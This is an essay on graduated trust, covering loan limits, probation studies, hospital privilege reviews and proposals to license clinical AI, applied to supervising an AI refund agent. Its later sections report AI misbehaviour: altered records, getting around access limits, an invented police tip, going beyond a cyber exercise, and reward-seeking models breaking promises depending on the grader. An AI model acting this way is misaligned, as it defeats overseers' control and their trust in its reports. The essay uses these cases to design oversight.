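Banks and insurers commonly give each loan officer or underwriter (the person who decides which risks to insure) a personal limit and raise it as that person gains experience. Suppose a new loan officer may approve loans of up to £10,000 alone, and the bank raises this limit to £50,000 after a year. If the officer makes 20 loans before anyone reviews them and no borrower repays anything, the bank loses at most £200,000 under the first limit and £1 million under the second. Actual losses would be far smaller, but the bank can calculate this maximum beforehand, and it holds even if the bank completely misjudged the officer.

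The bank's worst-case loss depends on the number of loans as well as their size, so the bank also has to cap the total or review the loans often. One reason to set the limit per borrower is that an officer could get around a per-loan limit by splitting a £30,000 loan into three. When the bank considers raising the limit, the officer's record of independent decisions includes only small loans. The bank could get better evidence by having the officer write recommendations on larger loans while a senior colleague decides.

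Hospitals limit trainees by type of decision instead of by amount. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires written rules on which trainees may write orders for patient care and which entries a supervising doctor must countersign. Its *Prepublication Standards* (2025), in force since January 2026, also require a hospital to describe how supervisors decide on each trainee's "progressive involvement and independence" in specific activities. A hospital could, for example, let a first-year resident order routine blood tests alone but require a second signature for a high-risk drug.

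### Probation as screening

An interview reveals little about how hard someone will work, and applicants know more about this than the employer does. *Behavioral Effects of Probation Periods* (Riphahn and Thalmaier, 1999) describes how economists came to see probation as a screening device that lets the employer watch a new worker before making a commitment. Probation matters most where dismissal is difficult later. In Germany, an employer could dismiss someone in the first six months without showing "proper cause". After that, the employer had to show it, and the labour courts interpreted the requirement strictly.

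Probation may also screen people before they start. In one model that Riphahn and Thalmaier discuss, jobs with probation have lower starting pay and larger raises later, which makes them less attractive to applicants who expect to fail. They cite Loh's study of the latest hires at 1,881 firms, which found that wages grew faster in jobs with probation and found some evidence of this self-selection among workers.

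Screening still requires someone to make a decision. Under *Section 6 of The Swedish Employment Protection Act* (2022), probation can last up to six months and becomes permanent employment unless the employer or the employee gives notice by the end. A manager can therefore make a permanent appointment by forgetting the date, whereas a student pilot's endorsement expires if the instructor forgets to renew it. In Britain, 62.2% of employers use a six-month period, according to Brightmine's *Probationary period research 2025* (2025), and more than eight in ten have a process for extending probation when someone underperforms. Extensions give an unsure manager more evidence, but they also make it easy to put off an unpleasant decision.

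The main weakness of this kind of screening is that a poorly motivated worker has every reason to imitate a good one until probation ends. Ichino and Riphahn (2004), in *Absenteeism and employment protection*, set this out in a simple model of a worker who likes time off but risks dismissal by taking it. The worker keeps increasing absence, *a*, until

1 = (1 − *p*) × *C*′(*a*) × (*V*ᴱ − *V*ᵁ)

The 1 on the left is the benefit of one more unit of absence. On the right, *p* is the strength of legal protection, from 0 (none) to 1 (dismissal is impossible), and *C*′(*a*) is how much that extra absence would raise the risk of dismissal without any protection. The last bracket is what the worker would lose by becoming unemployed. When probation ends, *p* jumps and the right-hand side shrinks, so the worker can take more time off before the two sides balance again. The model therefore predicts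 a sudden rise in absence on a known date.

### Absences at an Italian bank

Ichino and Riphahn (2005) tested this prediction at one of Italy's largest banks in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*. They studied 545 men and 313 women whom the bank hired for white-collar jobs between January 1993 and February 1995. For the first three months, the bank could dismiss them at will. After that, the workers had some of the strongest protection against dismissal in the developed world. The data record each person's sick days during 12 weeks of probation and the 40 weeks after it.

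Ichino and Riphahn report in their 2004 account of the study that employees were off sick for 0.68% of working time during probation and 1.50% afterwards, or about one day every 29 weeks compared with one every 13. The figures hardly changed after adjustment for the month of hiring, the employees' personal characteristics and conditions at their branches. All 858 people are in the data for the whole year, so the increase can't come from a change in who was working there.

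Absence jumped when the protection began, most clearly among the men, which suggests that the protection contributed to the increase. If newcomers had slowly learned from colleagues how much absence was normal, or had gradually stopped trying to impress their managers, absence should have crept up over the year.

More absence does not necessarily mean less honest work. Some new employees may have gone to work ill during probation and stayed home with similar illnesses afterwards. Ichino and Riphahn point out that working while sick can infect colleagues and make an illness worse. Absence is only one part of performance, and 1.5% is still low. But if the bank had used absence in the first 12 weeks to predict absence for the rest of the year, its prediction would have been less than half the actual figure.

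Later studies mostly support the idea that job security changes behaviour. In *Work Effort During and After Employment Probation*, Pfeifer (2010) found in a German company's personnel records that new white-collar workers had over 60% fewer days of absence in their three months of probation than in the following nine months. In *Dismissal protection and long‐term sickness absence*, Gürtzgen and Hiesinger (2025) studied the effects of a change in German law that exempted more small workplaces from dismissal protection. Fewer employees at the newly exempt workplaces took sick leave of over six weeks in their second year, because of changes in behaviour rather than in who was hired.

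Evidence from Chicago's public schools points more towards selection. From 2004, principals could dismiss teachers with less than five years' experience for any reason and without a hearing. Jacob (2013), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Teacher Effort*, estimates that this cut annual absences by roughly 10%. Most of the reduction came from changes in who was teaching, and young teachers without tenure changed their behaviour only modestly. So probation can work as a screen even when some people behave better during it. The Italian study could not have detected a selection effect, because it followed the same people throughout.

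Academic tenure involves a much longer trial period. Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work* describes an analysis of more than 12,000 academics. Their publication rate climbed until about the year before tenure and then settled near that peak. After tenure, their work became more novel but had less impact. If they had been publishing more in order to win tenure, they mostly continued to do so afterward. Universities may even want the change in the kind of work, since tenure is meant to let people take risks.

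### A qualified doctor at a new hospital

A surgeon who moves to another American hospital needs that hospital's permission to perform specific procedures there, even after twenty years of experience. These permissions are called privileges. The hospital checks the surgeon's licence and training, grants the privileges, and then reviews some of the early cases under each privilege.

This review is called focused professional practice evaluation. According to the Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, a hospital must carry it out for every new privilege, including those requested by doctors already on staff, with "no exemption based on board certification, documented experience, or reputation". The hospital must use evidence from its own patients. If the doctor has only a few cases there, the hospital may add records from another hospital, but they can't replace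 its own evidence.

Unlike a resident, the surgeon gets the authority before the hospital reviews their work. The review begins on the day the hospital grants the privilege, and much of it may consist of reading patients' records after the operations, so the surgeon can start on the equivalent of the refund agent's third rung. The hospital relies on the licence and earlier training to make serious incompetence unlikely, and on the review to find out whether the surgeon does well with the hospital's patients, staff and equipment. If the records would not show enough, the hospital can have a colleague watch the surgeon operate, or it can test the surgeon in a simulator.

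The Joint Commission's *Standards BoosterPak for Focused Professional Practice Evaluation/Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE/OPPE)* (2013), a guide for hospitals, suggests setting the length of the review by number of cases rather than by time when a procedure is rare, because months might pass without one. One review can cover a group of very similar procedures, for instance by looking at any ten cases from the group. Doctors with a documented record may get a shorter review, but every doctor must have one. The guide also recommends considering an outside reviewer when the procedure is new to the hospital or when the available reviewers are the doctor's economic competitors.

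Ongoing evaluation then lasts as long as the doctor holds the privilege. Under *MS.08.01.03* (2023), a Joint Commission standard that has since been renumbered, the results inform the decision to keep, change or revoke each privilege. The 2013 guide called for reviewing every doctor's data more than once a year, including doctors with no known problems.

A hospital must define in advance what will trigger another focused review. The trigger can be a single serious incident or a trend, such as rising infection rates or more patients returning to the operating room. The Joint Commission gives "three instances in three months" as an example of a threshold. Doing too few procedures can also trigger a review. Relias Media's *Medical staff* quotes a suggestion that a doctor who has not done a procedure for a set number of months should have the next one, two or three cases reviewed. The new review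 affects only the privilege in question, so a surgeon with too many infections after hip replacements can keep repairing knees.

Hospitals often fail to do all this properly. According to *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026), five of the ten most common findings about medical staff in the 2025 inspections concerned focused or ongoing review. Some hospitals had no record of reviewing newly appointed doctors. Others judged every specialty by the same general figures, such as length of stay and whether the paperwork was complete, which measure very little of an anaesthetist's skill. Inspectors also found staff giving sedation or joint injections without the privilege to do so. Vargas recommends random audits that compare the procedures staff have performed with those they are permitted to perform.

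### Caps, local review and random checks for an agent

The shop can limit its losses from a wrong promotion in the same way as the bank. If its agent handles 200 requests a day and may pay up to £20 on each, the shop can lose at most £4,000 a day, or £28,000 over a week without review. A second cap of £500 a day would reduce the weekly maximum to £3,500. The payment system should enforce both caps, and it should apply the £20 cap to the total refunded on each order. Otherwise a customer could get £60 back on one order by making three requests.

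A limit in pounds doesn't prevent the agent from disclosing a customer's address in an email. For actions like that, the limit has to depend on whether the shop can undo the result. The agent might be allowed to change a delivery date without approval, since a clerk can change it back, but need approval to send personal details to a new email address. The shop can also make some actions easier to undo. For example, it could hold refunds for 24 hours so that a clerk who reviews them the next morning can cancel a wrong one.

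A high score on a public test, or a supplier's report that the agent has handled a million refunds for other retailers, is an agent's equivalent of board certification. These are good reasons to try the agent, but the other retailers may have had simpler return policies or more honest customers, so the shop should still review the first cases of each type itself. This review matters more for an agent than for a surgeon, because a medical licence requires years of supervised work with patients, while a test score may be based on a few hundred written exercises.

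The rules for a renewed review also carry over fairly directly, though the shop would have to choose its own thresholds.

| Trigger at a hospital | Possible trigger for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| One serious incident | The agent pays a refund to the wrong person |
| Three instances in three months | The shop has to reverse three refunds in a month |
| A rate that is rising or higher than colleagues' | The agent's refunds need reversing more often than the clerks' |
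| A long time without doing the procedure | The first three gift card refunds after six months without any |

The response to errors should be equally narrow. A run of bad gift card refunds is a reason to require approval for those refunds again, but the agent can keep refunding broken kettles without approval unless the cause of the errors affects those refunds too.

The Italian study is a reason to keep checking after promotion, although its explanation doesn't apply to a frozen agent, which has no job to protect and does not relax when probation ends. But the agent's instructions may change with the promotion. If the shop then deletes a line telling the agent that a clerk will check each payment, the earlier record comes from a different configuration. An AI system may also have learned in training to produce what its grader rewards, so signs that someone is checking could affect its work.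 The shop can reduce both problems by giving the agent the same text before and after promotion and choosing cases for review at random once the agent has finished them.

Random checks need to cover enough requests to catch errors. Suppose the promoted agent handles 1,000 requests a week and gets 1% of them wrong. If a clerk reviews 50 at random, the chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. After four weeks and 200 reviews, it is about 87%. A weekly sample of 50 would expose a common fault within about a month but could easily miss a rare one, so the shop would still need the triggers and caps for rare faults. It could also follow Vargas's advice and compare the log of the agent's actions with the list of what it may do, in case its account has wider permissions than anyone intended.

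Probation may be useful for an agent even though no law stops the shop from switching it off, because the agent may become hard to remove in practice. If the shop signs a three-year contract and lets its refund clerks go, there may be nobody left who can take the work back by the time the random checks reveal a problem. For a real trial period, the shop would have to keep enough trained clerks until the trial ends.

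## Honesty, asking for help and accountability as conditions of trust

Caps and random checks limit an employer's losses when it trusts the wrong person. They protect patients much less, because a badly placed needle causes harm before anyone can review the record. So a supervisor deciding whether to leave a resident alone has to consider more than skill.

Suppose two residents each do 100 lumbar punctures. The first is very skilled and gets into difficulty only 5 times, but hides uncertainty and never calls for help. The second gets into difficulty 10 times and calls for help in 9 of them. With a supervisor in the room (level 2), the first resident is the safer choice, since the supervisor can see every difficulty and step in. With the supervisor elsewhere in the hospital (level 3), five of the first resident's patients go without needed help, compared with one of the second's. Yet ratings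 of technical skill at level 2 would favour promoting the first resident.

A supervisor can look for this weakness while still in the room. For example, a low platelet count makes bleeding after a lumbar puncture more likely, so the supervisor could read the patient's count beforehand and then ask the resident what it was. A resident who hasn't checked can admit it or make up a number, and the supervisor learns something about the resident's honesty that they couldn't learn from seeing the needle placed well.

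### Four conditions of trust

Ten Cate names four conditions for trusting a trainee. Ability means competence at the task, integrity means good intentions and honesty, reliability means conscientious and predictable work, and humility means seeing one's own limits and being willing to ask for help. The skilled resident has ability but lacks humility, and also lacks integrity if they invented the platelet count.

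For these conditions, ten Cate cites, among other studies, a 2008 study by Kennedy and colleagues of how supervisors judge a trainee's readiness for independent work during patient care. The conditions also draw on research on organisations. *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* (Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues, 2024) reports that writers on entrustment most often cite a 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which in its short form describes trust as "willingness to be vulnerable to another party who cannot be monitored or controlled". Mayer and colleagues based trustworthiness on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ten Cate's "integrity" covers the last two, and he adds reliability and humility.

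Humility matters more in clinical supervision than in many other relationships because the supervisor can still intervene if the trainee calls for help. Gin and colleagues also distinguish trusting someone from betting on them. An investor can judge a company's ability and honesty without believing it means well, but a supervisor who trusts a resident believes the resident wants what is best for the patient.

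Gin and colleagues describe a later model that adds a fifth quality, agency, which includes noticing what needs doing and doing it, even outside one's strict duties. Hospitals have good reason to want this in a resident, but a shop may not want it in a refund agent, whose permissions are supposed to determine what it does.

### What would count as evidence in an agent

The shop can work out what behaviour each of the four conditions would produce and check for it, without having to settle whether an agent has intentions or knows its limits.

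| Condition | What the shop could check in its refund agent |
|---|---|
| Ability | Whether it decides requests correctly, counted separately for each type |
| Integrity | Whether its reports of what it did match the payment system's records |
| Reliability | Whether it reaches the same decision when it gets the same request again |
| Humility | Whether it hands over the requests it would get wrong, and few others |

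An agent's reports are easier to check than a resident's. Suppose a shop's agent writes, "I confirmed the delivery date and refunded £18." The software that runs the agent can record every use of a tool, so the shop can check whether the agent opened the delivery record and how much it refunded. A hospital rarely has such a complete account of what a resident did alone with a patient.

The agent must not be able to alter the record of its actions. In experimental case studies by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, some agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. The cases show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. Even a protected log covers only actions. If a shop's agent says it refused a refund because the receipt looked forged, the shop can confirm the refusal but not the reason.

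Repeating a case matters because a language model can respond differently to the same text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and its actions affected real people and organisations. A tester who checked one of those runs at random would have had a 79% chance (34/43) of seeing nothing wrong. If each new run carried the same risk, five runs in a row would all show nothing wrong about 31% of the time.

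The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. The rate therefore doesn't apply to refunds, though the same arithmetic does. The shop should run each important test case many times, with small changes that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name or the order of the sentences. Consistency alone isn't enough, since an agent could wrongly refuse the same valid refund 20 times out of 20.

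### Scoring handovers both ways

A resident who calls the supervisor about every lumbar puncture is in effect still at level 2, even if certified at a higher level. Asking for help is useful only at the right times, so a score has to count both needless requests and failures to ask when help was needed.

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), human managers had 20 minutes to find errors planted in a set of documents, then chose whether to ask for a further review. Managers who asked gained money if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost money if they had caught most of them. In the comparison group, 98% asked when the review was free and 45% asked when a needless request cost money. When nearly everyone asks, a request gives almost no information about who needs help.

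The shop could test its agent on 200 requests, of which 40 need a person. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Needs a person (40) | Does not (160) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hands it over | 30 | 16 needless handovers |
| Agent decides alone | 10 missed handovers | 144 |

The agent failed to hand over in 10 of the 40 cases where it should have (25%) and handed over needlessly in 16 of the other 160 (10%). Combining the two rates into one accuracy figure would be misleading, because an agent that never handed over would score 80%, compared with this agent's 87% (174 of 200).

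The two errors also have very different costs. If a missed handover costs the shop £40 on average and a needless one takes 70p of a clerk's time, the errors in the table cost £411.20. More cautious instructions might lead to only 4 missed handovers but 60 needless ones. Accuracy would fall to 68%, but the errors would cost £202. The cautious version is better, provided the clerks still read every request it sends.

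Somebody has to decide which requests belong in the first column. The shop could use its own rules, such as "anything above £50", but then the score mostly measures whether the agent follows instructions, and software can enforce such rules without any judgement by the model. To test whether the agent recognises its limits, the shop could follow Wiles and colleagues and define the need for a person by the agent's performance. The agent would decide every request, including those it wants to hand over, in a copy of the system where no money moves, and a clerk would mark the decisions. Requests the agent got wrong would count as needing a person.

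After promotion, missed handovers are harder to find than needless ones. Clerks see every request the agent hands over, but they learn of a missed handover only if a customer complains or someone checks the requests the agent handled itself. The random sample therefore has to come from these requests.

### When good behaviour follows the grader

When a resident has admitted several mistakes without prompting, a supervisor reasonably concludes that the resident is honest and will stay honest when alone. This inference can fail with people, as it did at the Italian bank where absence doubled after probation. With an AI model, the way developers train it is a further reason for doubt.

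In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model could learn to do what its developers want or whatever it expects the grader to reward. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and trained the copies further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Some copies got documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others got documents in which these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave every copy a programming task in which it had to promise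 a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish.

Copies from late in the training run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For copies from early in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

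Højmark and colleagues tested whether the late copies had simply become better at absorbing the documents, using harmless matters of programming style such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the copies increasingly followed the grader when its preference conflicted with that of users, the company's leadership or an invented EU law. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the others. Better absorption of documents in general should have affected all the conflicts.

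The results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The copies had no safety training, so they differed from the product OpenAI sold, and the extra training on invented documents may have changed them in other ways. The study shows that a model's honesty can depend heavily on what it has learned about its grader, though it doesn't show that a refund agent built on a current model would behave like this. An agent's good record under review is therefore weaker evidence about its unreviewed work than the same record would be for a resident.

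The shop can try a crude version of the experiment by running the same requests twice, once with instructions saying that a clerk checks every payment and once with instructions saying that nobody does. If the agent is more careful when told that a clerk checks, the shop has good reason not to promote it. If there is no difference, the shop has learned less, because a model may treat such an instruction as part of a test. Højmark and colleagues put the information into training documents partly to avoid this problem.

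### Working around restrictions

Access restrictions are another test of humility. A resident who finds the drug cupboard locked should ask for the key, even if the lock is easy to pick. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got around similar restrictions. Some involved data that a website offered only to users with an access token or for a fee. In others, Claude used link-shortening services to bypass limits in its page-fetching tool.

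Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Claude sent the police an invented tip. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

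A collection of cases can't show how often Claude gets around restrictions, because it leaves out the times Claude met one and stopped. It also doesn't show why Claude acted as it did. The shortened web addresses are probably the most useful example for the shop, because Claude used them to get around a technical limit and not just an instruction. If the shop caps refunds at £20, its tests should include requests that the agent could complete only by getting around the cap, for instance by splitting a £30 refund into two.

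An agent can also be open about its actions and still do things it shouldn't. Anthropic's September assessment of earlier incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises, found no attempt to conceal evidence, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

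These incidents suggest that the shop should test an agent's openness about mistakes separately from its care about limits. A supervisor might expect a resident who shows the first to show the second, since both seem to come from concern for the patient. In Gin and colleagues' terms, promoting an agent is closer to placing a bet than to trusting a colleague. The shop can estimate how often the agent goes wrong and limit its own potential losses without having to believe that the agent means well.

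### Who answers for a mistake

A resident who neglects the duty that comes with a summative decision can lose the right to work unsupervised and, in a serious case, their job or career in medicine. The shop can take away its agent's payment tool or switch the agent off, which protects later customers. But the agent has no wages, licence or reputation to lose, and it can't compensate anyone.

Some companies nevertheless give agents job titles and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its chart. The experiment with planted errors tested how this affects supervision. All the managers reviewed the same kinds of documents, but some read that they had produced them themselves with an AI tool, some that ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, had produced them, and the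 rest that Alex, a human employee, had produced them.

The label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes across all 813 managers analysed, but it did have effects among those whose organisations already listed agents on their charts.

| Managers in organisations that list agents | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.07 lower |
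| Asked for a further review when a needless request cost money | 50% | 22 points higher |
| Share of responsibility the manager accepted | 51% | 9 points lower |
| Share assigned to the AI system | 19% | 8 points higher |

In relative terms, accuracy fell by 16% and requests for further review rose by 44%. The managers seem to have passed the checking on to someone else. One manager the researchers interviewed said of an AI's mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

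If 23% of the 813 belonged to this group, it had fewer than 190 people, or about 60 for each label, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The descriptions also differed in more than the label, because the AI employee had been on the team for six months, while the manager had only recently started using the tool. A longer working relationship might make people check less, but human Alex had also been there for six months, and accuracy did not fall for his documents. Organisations that list agents may be unusual in other ways too, although the researchers found that none of company size, industry or managers' own use of AI produced the same pattern.

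Press accounts have presented the finding as broader than it is. Dunham (2026) opens *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* by saying that managers review an AI's work less carefully once they think of it as a coworker, and only later explains that the label barely mattered for most of them. Krass writes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that the practice creates as many problems as it solves, but Wiles and colleagues did not estimate its benefits.

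The result still bears on the permission ladder. Wiles and colleagues cite the economists Aghion and Tirole, who distinguish formal authority, the right to approve, from real authority, effective control over the decision. On the "act after approval" rung, the clerks have formal authority. If they stop checking properly because they regard the refunds as the agent's responsibility, the agent gains real authority without anyone deciding to promote it. The shop could watch for this by planting a few wrong refunds among the drafts and counting how many the clerks catch.

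Since the agent can't bear a duty, somebody at the shop has to. Wiles told Dunham that every agent should have an owner, a person who is responsible if it does something wrong. At the shop, the owner could be the person who signs for the agent's authority to pay refunds. Wiles and colleagues found that the same group of managers both accepted less responsibility and checked less well, which makes this remedy plausible, but they did not test whether naming an owner improves checking.

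An owner also needs enough time to review the evidence and the power to disconnect the payment tool. If the agent pays 200 refunds a day, nobody can fairly hold the owner responsible for reading each one, but the owner can answer for the limits on the agent, the size of the random sample and the decision to leave the tool connected. Without that time and power, the owner can't answer for these either, and the shop has mainly chosen whom to blame. The customer's claim for a wrong refund would still be against the shop. If the owner leaves, the shop has to name a successor or take back the agent's authority to pay.

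## Schemes that apply entrustment to AI systems

Since late 2024, several groups have adapted the methods of professional training to decide how much authority an AI system should get. Doctors, medical educators and health policy researchers have written schemes for AI that helps teach and AI that treats patients. Computer scientists have also proposed levels and certificates for agents of any kind. All of these are proposals, supported so far mostly by argument.

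### Rating AI tools used in teaching

*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan, ten Cate and colleagues, 2025) proposes that educators decide how much to entrust to an AI tool one task at a time, as they would with a trainee. A medical school might use such a tool to screen applications or judge the quality of its teachers' written feedback. The paper assesses the tool's ability (whether it does the task accurately), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles), and proposes an entrustment scale specifically for AI.

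The list omits reliability and humility, which ten Cate requires of trainees. Both seem at least as important for a tool that may answer the same question differently on different days or fail to hand over a case it can't handle.

*SCALES-AI*, a scheme for teaching emergency medicine, adds equity to the three qualities. Its scale runs from 0, "not appropriate", to 5, "full autonomy for low-stakes tasks", and the level determines how closely people supervise the tool and how often they audit it. Raters must reassess the tool if its model, prompt, source documents or the relevant guidelines change, or if its output starts to drift. The scheme includes a form on which raters record their scores independently before they agree on one. A school could use these forms to measure how far its raters agree, which few committees that promote residents can do.

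Some philosophers would object to rating a tool's integrity or benevolence. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes a view on which trust requires being ready to feel betrayed, so people can rely on a tool but can trust only those who design or use it. If so, a benevolence score is a judgement about the company behind the tool, and the school should also look at that company's contract and test results. The schemes can still be used despite this objection, because SCALES-AI gives example indicators for each quality that raters can check. The labels are still a little risky, because a dean who reads "benevolence: 4" may infer more goodwill than the indicators support.

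### Levels ordered by possible harm

*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) ranks the jobs a school might give to AI by how much damage an unreviewed error could do.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Unreviewed decisions about admissions or grades |
| 1 | Clerical assistant | Formatting and translating |
| 2 | Learning aid | Quizzes and explanations |
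| 3 | Simulator or coach | Playing a patient |
| 4 | Co-designer of teaching | Helping to write examination questions |
| 5 | Decision support | Summarising a learner's record for a competency committee |

The levels mean almost the opposite of those on the medical scale. A resident at level 5 needs no supervisor, while an AI tool at level 5 needs local validation, an audit trail, an accountable person and a way for learners to appeal. A tool also can't advance from level 1 to level 5, because formatting handouts well is no evidence that it can summarise a learner's record fairly. A school can use the levels to decide how careful to be with a job, but not to judge whether a particular tool should be given more freedom in that job.

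A separate grid comes closer to that by combining the stakes with the AI's autonomy. A simulated patient can have a lot of autonomy because students are only practising. Patil and colleagues would restrict automated grading or put it under formal governance because both the stakes and the autonomy are high.

They also acknowledge that an AI system, unlike a trainee, does not learn from supervision or answer for its mistakes, and that it may get worse without warning when its maker updates the model. They therefore want schools to keep checking each tool and to record its version, settings and prompts.

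Whether a tool is safe to use also depends on who is using it. Patil and colleagues separate judging whether an AI can do a task from judging whether a learner can be trusted to use it, and *AI-PACE*, a framework for teaching about AI, makes a similar distinction. An experienced doctor may quickly spot a bad AI diagnosis that a student might believe. Likewise, the refund agent's drafts may be safe with a clerk who knows the policy but unsafe with a new one.

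### Licences for AI that treats patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A general-purpose model can interpret laboratory results, suggest doses and answer patients' questions, so a short list of tests can't cover everything it might do. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) argues for licensing such systems much as states license clinicians.

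Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reproduces their plan. The AI would first pass tests of predefined competencies, then go through a supervised pilot, or "residency", at an accredited health system. Its licence would state which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital could grant narrower privileges, as it does for a newly appointed surgeon, and could withdraw them or switch the model off. The AI would take updated tests every year. A board could put it on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke the licence, and a public database would list disciplined models.

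The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable when the AI's licence is restricted or its function is high-risk. Liability would move to the developer as the AI gained autonomy, for instance in lower-risk functions. This makes sense because a clinician who never sees a case can't catch the mistake, and it gives developers a reason not to seek more autonomy than their systems can handle. But it could also encourage hospitals to supervise less, since doing so might reduce their liability. *AI clinical judgment is what AI chatbots still lack* (2026), a physician's commentary on KevinMD, describes proposals to hold both the developer and the institution accountable, which would weaken that incentive.

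*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, applies entrustment to AI agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI must first score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialty examinations. It then treats a set number of patients at the clinic while clinicians review the cases. If it does well enough, it gets a one- or two-year licence for a defined scope in that setting, which might allow it to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe without a clinician.

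Bergman wants autonomy for AI because there is a shortage of doctors. He argues that AI that assists doctors can only stretch the existing supply, while AI that handles some of the care itself adds to it. Close supervision will be hardest to arrange in clinics with no doctor to spare, so the trial period might need reviewers from elsewhere.

The two plans seem to differ on what gets the licence. CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* reports that Bressman and colleagues would have developers obtain a licence for the base model. Bergman says the risk to patients lies in deployment. Bergman's view fits an agent better, since two shops could give the same model different instructions and payment tools and end up issuing very different refunds. Bressman and colleagues deal with differences in deployment partly through the hospital's own vetting, so much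 of the protection depends on how well each hospital does it.

### Objections to licensing

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call Bressman and colleagues' plan "a clever thought experiment" and welcome its flexibility in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the article proposing it. They think existing rules are adequate for many single-purpose tools. For the rest, they say somebody must still test each model's particular potential for harm before deployment, so some central regulation will probably remain necessary. Bressman and colleagues' plan allows for this by keeping the FDA's role before release.

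The editorial also doubts that medical boards' success with clinicians would carry over to AI, which requires different expertise. Bergman proposes that Congress create a federal office, funded by developer fees, that would set standards with help from bodies such as ACGME and the Joint Commission. Those bodies' expertise is in judging doctors, so their help would only partly answer the objection.

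Who sits on the board also matters because doctors on a licensing board may have a financial interest in keeping AI out. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would forbid regulations that protect the economic interests of "human incumbents". Developers have a financial interest in getting AI approved, so a board that relied on their tests would have the same problem as a shop where the person who bought the agent also grades its work.

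Supporters of licensing disagree about which examination to use. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, writes that passing a board-style examination is "no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model can excel at the questions and still invent facts, flatter users or behave unpredictably with real patients. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist, wants tests designed for AI, since a model can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another (Awesome Capital, *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?*, 2026, a repost of a Medscape article).

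An examination for people tests only a sample of their skills. A candidate who correctly adjusts one drug dose for kidney disease can probably adjust others, and has also spent years on wards. Neither can be safely assumed of a model. Bergman and colleagues require supervised work after the examination, and if nearly every leading model passes, most of the evidence will have to come from the cases reviewed during that work.

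A licence also needs an enforceable boundary. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies over Emilie, a chatbot that claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number. Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, consider this an unusually easy case. A chatbot that claims no credentials can drift from emotional support into diagnosis without crossing a clear line, and they think this may require rules written for conversational AI. A licence to take medical histories but not give advice would have the same problem. A limit on a shop's payments is easier to enforce because it is clear whether a payment has been made.

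Others object that the licensing plans assume too much about the value of human supervision. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* disputes Wachter's view that doctors working with AI will provide the best care, at least for the thinking parts of medicine. A trial period could help settle this for each task if it recorded the AI's decision before the clinician changed it. If patients did worse when clinicians overruled the AI, it would be hard to argue that continuing to review every case protects patients.

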